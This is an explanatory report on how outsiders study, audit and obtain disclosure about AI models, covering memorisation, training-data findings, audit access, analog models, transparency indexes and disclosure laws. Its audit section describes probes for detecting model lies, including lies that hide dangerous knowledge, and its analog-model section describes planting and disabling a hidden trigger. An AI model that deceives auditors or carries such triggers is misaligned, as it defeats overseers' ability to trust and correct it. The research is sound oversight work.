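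The model may also change without notice. The Associated Press reported on Bridget, Sophie and Brad on 6 August 2025, and the next day OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. A parent who repeated the prompts that weekend would have been testing a different model. APIs often offer fixed, dated versions, which helps researchers repeat an experiment, but the website most people use may have filters and instructions that the API lacks. Researchers therefore have to choose between testing a stable model and testing the one the public uses.

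In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and more than 20 colleagues, including Southen, proposed a "safe harbor" for research on AI models. Developers would promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find (the legal safe harbor), and not to suspend their accounts for that testing (the technical safe harbor). Independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance, so that the company does not choose who tests its models, and a researcher who loses an account would receive reasons and a chance to appeal. Many software firms already make similar promises to security researchers, but those promises typically cover break-ins and not biased or dangerous answers.

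The proposal would remove researchers' fear of losing their accounts at little expense to developers. But a company's promise binds only that company, so a prosecutor or a copyright owner could still take legal action. People with bad intentions would also claim to be researchers, and screening them out properly would be slow. Nor would a safe harbour give researchers more access, or require developers to announce changes to their models or explain hidden rules like the three-hour delay.

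### Open weights and memorised books

A researcher who downloads a model's weights avoids most of these obstacles. No company can close her account, and the file on her computer does not change. She can also measure things that a hosted model's answers reveal only roughly. The clearest example so far involves copyright.

Authors and publishers have long argued that AI models contain copies of their books, while developers have replied that models learn patterns and do not store texts. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, including the copyright scholar Mark Lemley, tested this on more than a dozen open-weight models. They gave each model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of 100-token passages from published books and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly.

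That probability is the product of 50 probabilities, one for each token, so it falls quickly if the model gives the correct tokens lower probabilities. To have an even chance of reproducing the whole passage, a model must give the correct next token a probability of about 98.6% on average (0.986^50 ≈ 0.5). A model can't reach that by imitating an author's style, so if it does so for passage after passage, its weights contain the text in some form.

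Meta's Llama 3.1 70B passed this test for about 42% of the first Harry Potter book but 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. Most books were like *Sandman Slim*, with only traces of the text memorised. Larger models had generally memorised more than smaller ones.

The weights made the measurement practical because the researchers could read each token's probability directly, however small. With a chatbot that returns only text, someone would have to ask repeatedly and count the successes. If the model reproduces a passage once in a thousand attempts, seeing it once would take about a thousand questions, and a long novel contains thousands of passages. The developer might also have added a filter that blocks long quotations, in which case the results would reflect the filter instead of the model.

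The result helped neither side as much as it had hoped. Developers could no longer claim that models never store books, while authors who wanted to sue as a group, such as Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, faced evidence that their cases differ enormously. For the public, the study replaced a dispute about what models do in principle with book-by-book measurements that other researchers could repeat.

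The finding is also awkward for developers of open models. If the law treats a model that contains a novel as a copy of that novel, a company that releases the weights may be distributing copies, while a company that keeps its model on its own computers can at least filter the model's output. Keeping weights private makes such findings slower to obtain and less exact but does not prevent them altogether, since some of the same researchers later extracted long stretches of books from hosted models.

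### Open data: LAION-5B and Books3

Cooper and his colleagues needed more than the model weights to know which books to try. They drew their texts from Books3, a collection of pirated books whose contents outsiders knew because earlier developers had published their training data.

The best-known discovery of this kind concerned LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. The German non-profit LAION released it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory compared images from the list with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material and passed suspected matches to child protection bodies for confirmation. He reported more than 3,200 suspected images, of which outside organisations had confirmed about 1,000. LAION withdrew the dataset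 at once and published a cleaned version the following year, with more than 2,000 links removed.

This work required access to the training data. A user of Stable Diffusion could have noticed that the model produced disturbing pictures, and someone with its weights could have studied how, but neither could have shown what it had been trained on. The finding moved the debate about AI and child abuse from users' requests to the data developers collect. It also allowed LAION to delete the links and developers to check their own copies of the dataset.

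Books3 had a similar history. A programmer assembled the collection in 2020, and the research group EleutherAI included it in a large public training set called the Pile. In 2023 the journalist Alex Reisner used identifying numbers in the raw text to work out the titles and authors of more than 170,000 books. *The Atlantic* then published a search tool that let writers look up their own names. The argument over training data had been about unidentified text, but now thousands of novelists and historians knew that specific books of theirs were in the collection.

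Both examples raise the suspicion that organizations are punished for being open. LAION faced an international scandal over its data, while outsiders could not run the same check on developers who had not published their image collections. Meta named Books3 as a source in its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model, and authors quoted that paper when they sued the company in July. That same month Meta released Llama 2, this time saying little more about the training data than that it came from publicly available sources.

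Closed developers faced lawsuits too. Authors sued OpenAI, and a lawsuit against Anthropic revealed that the company had downloaded millions of pirated books. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle it. But uncovering the downloads took a court with the power to demand documents, a large legal team and claimants who already suspected something. Thiel and Reisner needed only the data, time and skill. Developers who opened their data therefore faced scrutiny that came earlier, cost less and was open to anyone, and their competitors could see the consequences.

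This shows that voluntary openness about data is fragile. It does not show whether closed datasets are cleaner or dirtier than open ones, because outsiders cannot inspect the closed ones to compare them. A legislator who wants discoveries like Thiel's to continue cannot rely on developers to volunteer their data, and might have to require disclosure from all of them at once so that those who are open about their data do not suffer for it.

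Open data carries risks in such cases. Anyone who knew how to search LAION's list could use it to find illegal images, and people who had already downloaded the list still had it after the withdrawal. Access to data is also less useful than its advocates sometimes hope. In an overview of open models, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguished between scrutinising a model and replicating it. Access to the training data may help explain a model's answers, but replicating the model typically takes access to nearly all of its components and its development process. Few outsiders could afford to replicate a model even with all of that.

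### Whether queries are enough for an audit

An audit differs from the tests above because people rely on its result. A regulator may allow a product, or a court may believe a company, because an auditor found nothing wrong. Researchers disagree about whether auditors can do this work from outside.

Cen and Alur (2024) argued in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need, at minimum, to be able to query the model. Querying produces concrete evidence about the particular system, works whatever the model's design, and carries fewer risks for the developer than deeper access. Their further claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice is too strong. OpenAI's chatbot behaved differently on old and new accounts, and a developer that recognises an auditor's account could serve it a better-behaved model.

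*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives several reasons why auditors need more than the ability to query a model. Auditors who can only send queries must search for failures by trial and error, and there are more possible prompts than anyone could try. With access to the model's internals, they can calculate which small change to a prompt would push the model hardest towards a forbidden answer, and so find failures that guessing would miss. If they find none, that is better evidence of safety than a long run of unsuccessful guesses. They can also retrain the model briefly to see whether a dangerous ability returns. If it does, the safety training had only taught the model to decline, without removing the ability.

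Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see materials such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results, which a developer can share without handing over the weights. Auditors can use these materials to aim their tests at likely weaknesses. Common Sense Media's testers, for example, would have designed a better experiment if they had been able to read OpenAI's specification for parental alerts.

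The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since queries can be both necessary and insufficient. For years, nobody had measured how much researchers gain from each extra level of access. Goyal, Cen and Ho attempted this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026). Cen was one of the two researchers who had called queries the minimum.

The researchers treated an auditor as having three resources: access to the model's internals, data (the number of queries), and computing power. For each of three audit tasks, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job, and gave them different combinations of the three resources. For two tasks, they built more than a thousand tiny classifiers with known properties so they could check each probe's verdict. For the third, they used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion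 parameters.

The scores for the second and third tasks measure how well a probe separates guilty cases from innocent ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Audit task | With the model's outputs only | What seeing the internals added | What more queries added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups | Accurate with 100 queries and a large probe | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes |
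| Spotting a developer that reports the answer to a different question | 0.50, whatever the data and computing power | 0.08 from the raw score behind the answer, and about 0.11 more from the internal layers | Gains up to about 100 queries |
| Telling a language model's lies from its honest replies | 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts | 0.98 with one internal layer and 3,000 transcripts | About 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them |

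The first result makes sense because a gap between two groups is a difference between two averages of outputs. Suppose a lender's software approves 60% of one group and 50% of another. An outsider who submits 50 test applications for each group will estimate the ten-point gap with a standard error of about ten points, so she could easily miss it. With 5,000 for each group, the standard error falls to about one point and the gap is clear. For questions like this, a journalist with an API account and money for thousands of queries can do nearly as well as an insider, and a query limit may hinder her more than not having the weights.

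Queries are useless for the second task because the auditor can't tell from an answer alone whether the company has substituted a plausible answer to some other question. The company would find it much harder to consistently fake the many layers of calculation behind an answer. Even with full access, detection was far from perfect, with an average score of only about 0.7. An auditor who doubts the company's honesty needs internal access, especially when the company has the most reason to refuse it.

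Lie detection fell in between. Nearly all of the benefit came from the internal layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A company could therefore give an auditor most of what she needs by granting access to only that layer. Goyal and colleagues describe the trade-off as an exchange rate and suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over it, with more queries or computing power making up for access that a company won't give. The rate varies between models, however. With only the text of the replies, probes scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so a rule that gives auditors enough access to one model could give them too little access to another.

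The probes had learned from models that researchers had instructed to deceive. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on models that lied for other reasons, such as to hide dangerous knowledge, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Some probes did no better than chance on one kind of lie. More access sometimes made the results worse, probably because the probes had overfit their training examples. An auditor with complete access whose probe scored very well on her own test could still miss the deception she was looking for.

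The study does not settle the dispute with Casper and colleagues. Goyal and colleagues varied how many layers a probe could read, but they did not use the methods that Casper and colleagues value most, which are retraining the audited models, using internal information to search for damaging prompts, and consulting documents. The classifiers in two of the tasks took five numbers as input and are much simpler than a chatbot. The charts of trade-offs also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are. The study's more lasting contribution is to how legislators might define access. If a law does not say how many queries auditors may send, they could be unable to check for discrimination, and even a generous number of queries could be insufficient to check for fraud without other kinds of access.

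### Whether open models can stand in for closed ones

Goyal and colleagues could run the lie-detection experiment because the four language models were open-weight. Much of what the public knows about how AI models work internally comes from studies of open-weight models, so it matters how far the findings apply to the closed models that most people use.

Some researchers measure how far open models trail closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated an average lag of about three months on its index of general capabilities. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Hedlin (2026) cites that estimate in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, an opinion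 article in favour of American open models, and says that the general gap is narrowing. The two figures measure different abilities, so they do not show that the gap grew between 2025 and 2026.

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on how fast models improve. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, a model four months behind could complete tasks half as long, and one seven months behind could complete tasks less than a third as long. These comparisons also leave out any better model that a developer uses only internally.

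The lag matters less for some questions than for others. Researchers can learn a good deal from a half-year-old model about whether language models store books, or whether a lie leaves traces inside a network, because older and newer models work in broadly similar ways. If anyone will be able to download today's closed capabilities by next spring, legislators can also treat an expert's test of a closed model as a rough preview of what the public, including criminals, will soon have. Users can often remove an open model's safeguards easily, which is dangerous but also lets researchers see the abilities that refusals hide.

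Open models are a poor substitute for closed ones on other questions. Researchers could not have learned from Llama whether ChatGPT alerts parents, because the alerts are part of OpenAI's product. They also can't use open models to study abilities those models lack, so researchers with only open models will be most out of date when closed ones begin to do something new and dangerous. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models now come from Chinese developers, whose training data and obligations differ from those of OpenAI or Anthropic. An outsider who finds political bias in a Chinese model therefore learns very little about bias in an American one.

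### Small "analog" models

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing these accidental stand-ins with models built for the purpose. The law would require any laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a much smaller one as well, called an analog model. The laboratory would train the analog on the same data with the same objectives, and would then use the frontier model's outputs to teach it, a technique called distillation. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% of the frontier model's parameters. The laboratory would release the analog's weights under a permissive licence one to three months after the frontier model, along with documentation and a general description of the training data.

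With an analog, outsiders could study a model related to the company's own instead of an unrelated one, while the company kept its valuable product private. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with eight billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. They expect researchers to find faults and remedies in the small model that also apply to the large one.

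The evidence for that last step comes mainly from two sets of experiments with steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, for example towards refusing a request. In one set, researchers planted a hidden trigger in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and found a vector that disabled it. They then translated the vector to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where the trigger went from working almost every time to less than 5% of the time. In the other set, researchers moved vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they worked about as well as vectors made for that model.

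These results are encouraging, but they cover a much smaller gap in model size than the proposal does. The largest jump was from one billion parameters to eight billion. An analog at 0.5% to 5% of a frontier model's size would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its relative, and nobody has shown that remedies work across a gap that large. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that the research is at an early stage and that the largest models may behave in ways that small ones never do. All of them work at the company Martian, and one of them, Narmeen Oozeer, led the experiments with the hidden trigger. They also cite findings that models of different sizes come to represent information in similar ways, and an OpenAI experiment in which GPT-4 learned from a much smaller model's answers. This evidence makes transfer more plausible, but it does not test whether a remedy found in an analog would work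 in its relative. They also cite the popularity of Meta's Llama models among researchers, which shows that people will use open weights if they can get them. But Llama was not a small copy of a private model, so its popularity does not show that findings transfer from a copy to the original.

The cost estimate is probably too low as well. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that, with the same training data, cost should rise roughly in line with a model's size. An analog would then cost 0.5% to 5% as much as the larger model, which is five to 50 times their estimate. They answer that a laboratory could reuse the data and equipment from the main training run. A company that can afford a frontier model could afford even the higher figure, so this objection weakens their estimate more than their proposal.

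The usefulness of analogs would depend on the question. Bias from the training data would probably appear in both models, since they share the data. Larger models memorise more, so an analog could wrongly reassure authors whose books the larger model had memorised. Goyal and colleagues found that lie detectors failed on unfamiliar lies even within a single model, which is a reason for caution about detectors that have to work across models. The proposal asks only for a general description of the data, so it would not allow a discovery like the one in LAION-5B. The duty begins with a release, so it would not cover models that a developer uses only internally.

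Analogs would also have to compete with existing open models, many of which have far more than eight billion parameters and are more capable. An analog's advantage would be its resemblance to the laboratory's full model, so its value depends on how close that resemblance is. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest a voluntary first year, which would be a good time for a laboratory to check whether its full model shares the faults that outsiders find in the analog. Only the laboratory would have both models, so the public would learn the result only if the company chose to publish it.

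## What AI companies publish and what the law requires

Only the company would know whether a smaller analog of its model had the same faults. A company that runs a hosted model also has other records that matter for regulation, such as what people ask, how often the safeguards fail and what its own tests showed before release. Everyone else depends on what the company chooses to publish or what the law requires it to report.

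### System cards, safety frameworks and usage reports

A system card describes one model at the time of its release. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes the conclusions. Readers cannot tell whether the developer left out other tests it ran. They also cannot repeat tests run on a version without safeguards, because the public never gets that version.

A safety framework is a company's policy on which abilities it would treat as dangerous in future models and what it would do if a model acquired them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its competitors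 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could do much better with methods the industry already uses. The benchmark is demanding, and it comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this one. The scores measure what the documents promise, which may differ from what the companies do.

The wording of the frameworks matters more than the scores, because outsiders can show that a company broke a commitment only if the commitment was specific. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" a step or would act "as appropriate", even for decisions as serious as pausing development, and often did not say who would decide. None scored 25% or higher for defining how much risk it would accept. Some later weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

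Usage reports cover what people do with a model after its release. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, reviewed 13 organisations and more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). It found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs. It rated the leading companies' progress on sharing usage information since 2025 as "significant". The published summary lists the other companies' progress as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. On reporting incidents and violations of their policies, the leaders' progress was moderate and everyone else's limited.

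Partnership on AI also found that the public does not know how common the harms are. Companies report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but not how common other misuse is. Some companies voluntarily disclose security incidents but often overlook wider harms to users and society. The company that hosts a model could supply much of the missing information, since only it can count the conversations behind users' reports. Privacy is a weak reason for withholding these figures, since Partnership on AI concluded that hosts can track how and why people use their models without compromising their privacy.

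Developers of open-weight models often don't have these figures because they cannot see conversations with copies that people run on their own computers. Partnership on AI also found that guidance on reporting the impact of open models is hard to put into practice. Open weights let outsiders study a model closely but make it harder to count how often it does harm.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

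The best-known attempt to measure disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. Foundation models are general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. The researchers give each company up to 100 points for what it makes public about its flagship model, from the training data to the effects on society. For the 2025 edition, seven companies submitted reports on their models and the researchers compiled them for six others, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

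The points reward disclosure rather than good conduct, so a company that admitted to paying its data workers badly could score higher than one that paid them well and published nothing about it.

The ten companies in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) were most open about what helps to sell a model. On average they earned 63% of the available points for basic facts about it and 62% for its capabilities. They earned 24% for its risks, 20% for its data, and 17% each for the labour and computing power that went into it. Training data and computing power were still among the most opaque subjects in 2025, along with how people use the models and how that use affects society.

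*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. The drop may partly reflect changes to the index rather than greater secrecy among companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the researchers updated their indicators for the first time in 2025 and added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored in the bottom half.

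The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much the newcomers lowered the average. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta averaged 30, and Meta scored 31, so DeepSeek and Alibaba together scored about 59. The four newcomers therefore averaged about 22, and the nine other companies about 49. On this estimate, the newcomers account for roughly half of the fall. The remaining nine points come from some mixture of new indicators, other changes in the list of companies and real reductions in disclosure.

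Some of the reductions were real. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 after it did not publish a technical report on Llama 4, and Mistral's fell from 55 to 18. Google published its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Other companies' scores rose. AI21 Labs went from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, and IBM reached 95, the highest score so far. IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and the only one to let outside bodies such as auditors see the data.

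In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so the score partly measures how much effort a company puts into taking part. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses also earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosures about how they made their models. This is probably because a business customer can ask for documents before signing a contract, while someone using a free chatbot cannot. The companies with the most influence on the public are therefore not the ones that disclose the most to it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the industry association Frontier Model Forum, scored in the exact middle of the ranking. The index suggests that these companies want to avoid a low score but have little reason to seek a high one.

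Open weights do not guarantee transparency either. IBM and AI21 Labs, which publish the weights of their flagship models, averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which also do so and have far more influence, averaged 30. Legislators who want to know how companies make and test their models would not find out simply by encouraging them to release weights.

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by the start of December 2026, so the Index does not yet show whether the disclosure laws that applied that year changed what companies publish.

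### Research that companies kept back

Companies also study the effects of their own products, and according to press reports, some hold back the results. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and could delay strategically important work on generative AI by six months. Staff also said the company was reluctant to publish results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than their rivals. In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do, and that this had contributed to at least two people leaving its economic research team. OpenAI replied that it had widened the team's work.

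These reports rest largely on unnamed insiders, and outsiders cannot count unpublished papers. Companies do publish some unwelcome findings. Partnership on AI notes that they have pointed to risks for entry-level workers, but it also found that they had published no research on the risks of worker abuse and the sourcing of labour for AI.

Selective publication can mislead even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company carries out ten studies of how its models affect jobs, and five find harm. If it publishes the five favourable studies and one of the others, readers will see harm in one study out of six, although the company found it in half. A legislator who asked the company for evidence and received only those six papers would underestimate how often its studies found harm.

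### What the laws send to the public and to officials

Since 2025 several governments have stopped relying on voluntary disclosure alone. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the rules in California, New York and the EU as of January 2026. A U.S. federal law is still only a proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is a bill in the House of Representatives. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme for testing models (America First Policy Institute, *Under the Radar*, 2026).

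| Rules | What the public receives | What goes only to officials | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; reports of serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
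| EU rules for general-purpose models | A summary of the training data, and in some cases shortened safety documents | Full safety frameworks and detailed reports on the most capable models; reports of serious incidents | In force since August 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, a redacted yearly audit and a list of large developers | Unredacted versions of published reports; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | In House committees, with one sponsor rewriting it |
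| Executive Order 14409 | Apparently nothing | Access to new models for up to 30 days before their release to other trusted partners | Issued on 2 June 2026, voluntary |

The date for New York comes from Mondaq's "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (April 2026). Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups it with the California and New York laws as closely related frontier-safety statutes that the federal bill would override.

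The California and New York laws and the federal bill mainly address catastrophes. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot gave 500 people dangerous advice about their medicines in 500 separate conversations, that would probably not count. The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider and includes serious harm to one person's health, but companies report such incidents to officials. The laws therefore do little about the gap that Partnership on AI identified. In September 2026, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology co-wrote a paper warning that the industry's own proposals for outside audits also mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for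 AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks can also give them a reason to keep those frameworks vague. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million under SB 53 for violating its own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promised to stop work at a defined test score would face much greater legal risk than one that promised to act "as appropriate". The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by letting a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks, and by requiring yearly audits by an independent firm. Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify companies' reports under either state law.

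The bill would let companies black out trade secrets, details of their safeguards, and anything that might endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They would have to describe and justify each omission and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Readers would at least know that something was missing, which companies don't have to reveal in a system card. Companies would also have to report the result of every catastrophic-risk assessment they made of a new model under their framework, so they could not publish only the reassuring ones. The bill is less clear about whether the Under Secretary would receive the full report of the yearly audit. One passage gives her only the redacted version, while the general rule on redactions seems to entitle her to the unredacted one.

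Another clause in the U.S. House of Representatives bill would let a company postpone its public report if, for security reasons, it released a model only to customers who had agreed to keep it confidential. The Under Secretary would get the report immediately, but the public would not get it until the company released the model without that condition.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Trahan, a Democrat, and four other members, and the House sent it to two committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. The Democrats then won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico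 report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. If the current Congress does not pass it by early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

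A federal law could also reduce what the public learns in some states. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to publish information, undergo audits or report incidents related to catastrophic risk. Politico's report suggests that Trahan's new version would override only weaker state laws. According to Saxena, the larger draft that the FRONTIER Act came from would have gone further by suspending California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Such summaries can show researchers and authors where to look, though they would not have let anyone find the abuse images in LAION-5B.

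Under the executive order, officials would test models using classified benchmarks, so citizens would not know what officials had found or why they had allowed a release. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported in July that both technology companies and policy groups were worried about the government's lack of transparency on how it influences releases.

### Models used only inside the company

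Many disclosure duties begin when a company releases a model, but companies also use models internally, sometimes long before release or without ever releasing them. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimated that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a two-month lead means the internal models can complete tasks about 40% longer. The institute believes the lead is growing because companies now often give a new model to selected partners before releasing it to the public. Acharya and Delaney note in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that in 2025 OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition but did not plan to release it for months.

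Kwon and Casper argue that internal use can be riskier than public use. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model read private code, change experimental code or start training runs, which a chatbot on a public website cannot do. Companies also use their models to design the next ones, so decisions hidden from outsiders affect which models the public gets and when. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

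Several arguments favor lighter rules for internal use than for release. A company knows its employees and can monitor what they do, and it can withdraw an internal model more easily than an open-weight one. Internal use may also reveal faults before millions of people encounter them. If the law made internal use as burdensome as release, companies might release models sooner and test them less. These arguments do not justify keeping internal use entirely hidden.

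Federal and state measures differ in how they treat internal models. An earlier federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would have allowed enforcement only when a company released a system. Executive Order 14409 covers models that a company plans to release to others, and it is unclear whether officials could test models still in development. California's and New York's laws explicitly cover internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines key terms such as "extensively", which helps determine how much internal use brings a model under the rules.

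The EU rules probably cover more than they appear to, because they apply when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use and exempt only systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A model that writes ordinary software for a company would be unlikely to qualify for that exemption. One that helps to design its successor might, and the company would have an obvious interest in claiming that it does. Even if the rules apply, the detailed report on a model is not due until the company puts the model on the market. Until then, officials rely mainly on the company's general safety framework.

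Internal models also change more often. A released model has a version number and customers who notice changes, while engineers can retrain an internal one every week and connect it to other systems. The California and New York laws require quarterly summaries but do not define which changes require an earlier one. If a model acquires a dangerous ability in the first week of a quarter, the next summary may not come for almost three months.

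Officials also have trouble finding out which models exist. The America First Policy Institute cites Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever. The company has never released a model, and the institute says the American government knows nothing about it. The Risk Evaluation Act would have let regulators demand code, data and weights, but they would first have had to know which company to ask. Registration helps regulators identify companies. The RAISE Act requires it, and the FRONTIER Act would require it of developers that have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. The revenue condition could exempt a company that has spent billions of investors' dollars but sold nothing.

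### What to disclose about internal models

Information about an internal model can cover what it can do, how staff use it, what safeguards apply to it, or who is responsible for it. Disclosing each kind would help the public in a different way and carry different risks.

If companies published test scores for unreleased models, legislators would learn what is coming, which is the information most obviously missing from a debate based on older models. Rivals would also learn how far ahead a company is, which could speed up competition, and foreign spies would learn which company to target. The scores might also mislead people, because developers often improve a model considerably before release.

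Figures on use, such as how much research a model carries out or how much computing power a company gives it, would show whether AI systems were starting to build their successors, but competitors could use them to guess the company's plans. A detailed account of safeguards would let outside experts look for weaknesses, but it could help an intruder or a disloyal employee do the same. Disclosing who may halt an internal model, and how often anyone has done so, would carry very little risk, though this information is also the easiest for a company to make look better than its actual practice.

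In 2026 the America First Policy Institute proposed three options for companies' internal models. The government could extend the voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409 to these models, require the leading companies to submit them to its agencies, or have those companies report regularly, for instance every month. The reports might include benchmark scores, the computing power used internally, and weaknesses in the models and their infrastructure. Each option would apply once a model matched or beat the company's best on the classified benchmarks. The institute fears that companies would otherwise avoid the rules by altering a model slightly or claiming they did not intend to release that version.

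These proposals would inform only officials. The institute's main concerns are that foreign governments could steal the models, or that employees could misuse them, before the American government knew the models existed. Public debate is not among its aims. Acharya and Delaney also want more transparency and oversight of internal models, but stress that companies must still protect them from rivals, hackers and hostile states. They consider these models an important American advantage.

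The FRONTIER Act is a partial compromise. A company's published framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, but citizens would not learn from it that a particular model existed. The Under Secretary would receive the quarterly risk summaries, and the Secretary of Commerce could order a company to restrict internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Politico, Trahan's new version would add disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

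### Trade secrets, security and public debate

Companies have good reasons to keep some information private. Competitors could copy an expensive training method, and a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help people who want to misuse it. These reasons do not cover everything companies withhold. Knowing how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice would not help a rival build a better model, and it would be almost useless to an attacker. Companies are more likely to withhold that figure to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits.

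According to Stanford HAI, ten of the thirteen companies in the 2025 Index disclosed none of the key information about their environmental impact, such as energy use, carbon emissions and water use. Rivals could use the energy consumption of a single training run to estimate how much computing power went into it. They would learn much less from a yearly total for a company's data centres, and that total would be more useful to people worried about their electricity bills. IBM's score of 95 shows that a large company can disclose nearly everything the Index asks about. But IBM does not compete to build the most powerful models, so its score is weak evidence of how much disclosure would harm OpenAI or Google.

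Reporting to officials has advantages. A company may describe an embarrassing failure more frankly if the report will not be made public, and officials can examine details that would be dangerous to publish. Dewey's division of labour between experts and the public allows for this. A confidential summary that led the government to stop a dangerous experiment would protect people even if they never heard about it.

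Dewey also expected the public to judge the experts' findings, which it can do only if it receives them. Partnership on AI argues that private disclosure alone cannot create the trust and accountability that public transparency makes possible. It offers no measurement to support this, but for public debate the point hardly needs one, because citizens cannot judge how officials responded to a report they are not allowed to read. The FRONTIER Act would restrict access to the confidential reports to staff who need to know. Even Congress would receive only a yearly summary of incidents, without company names, starting in 2028.

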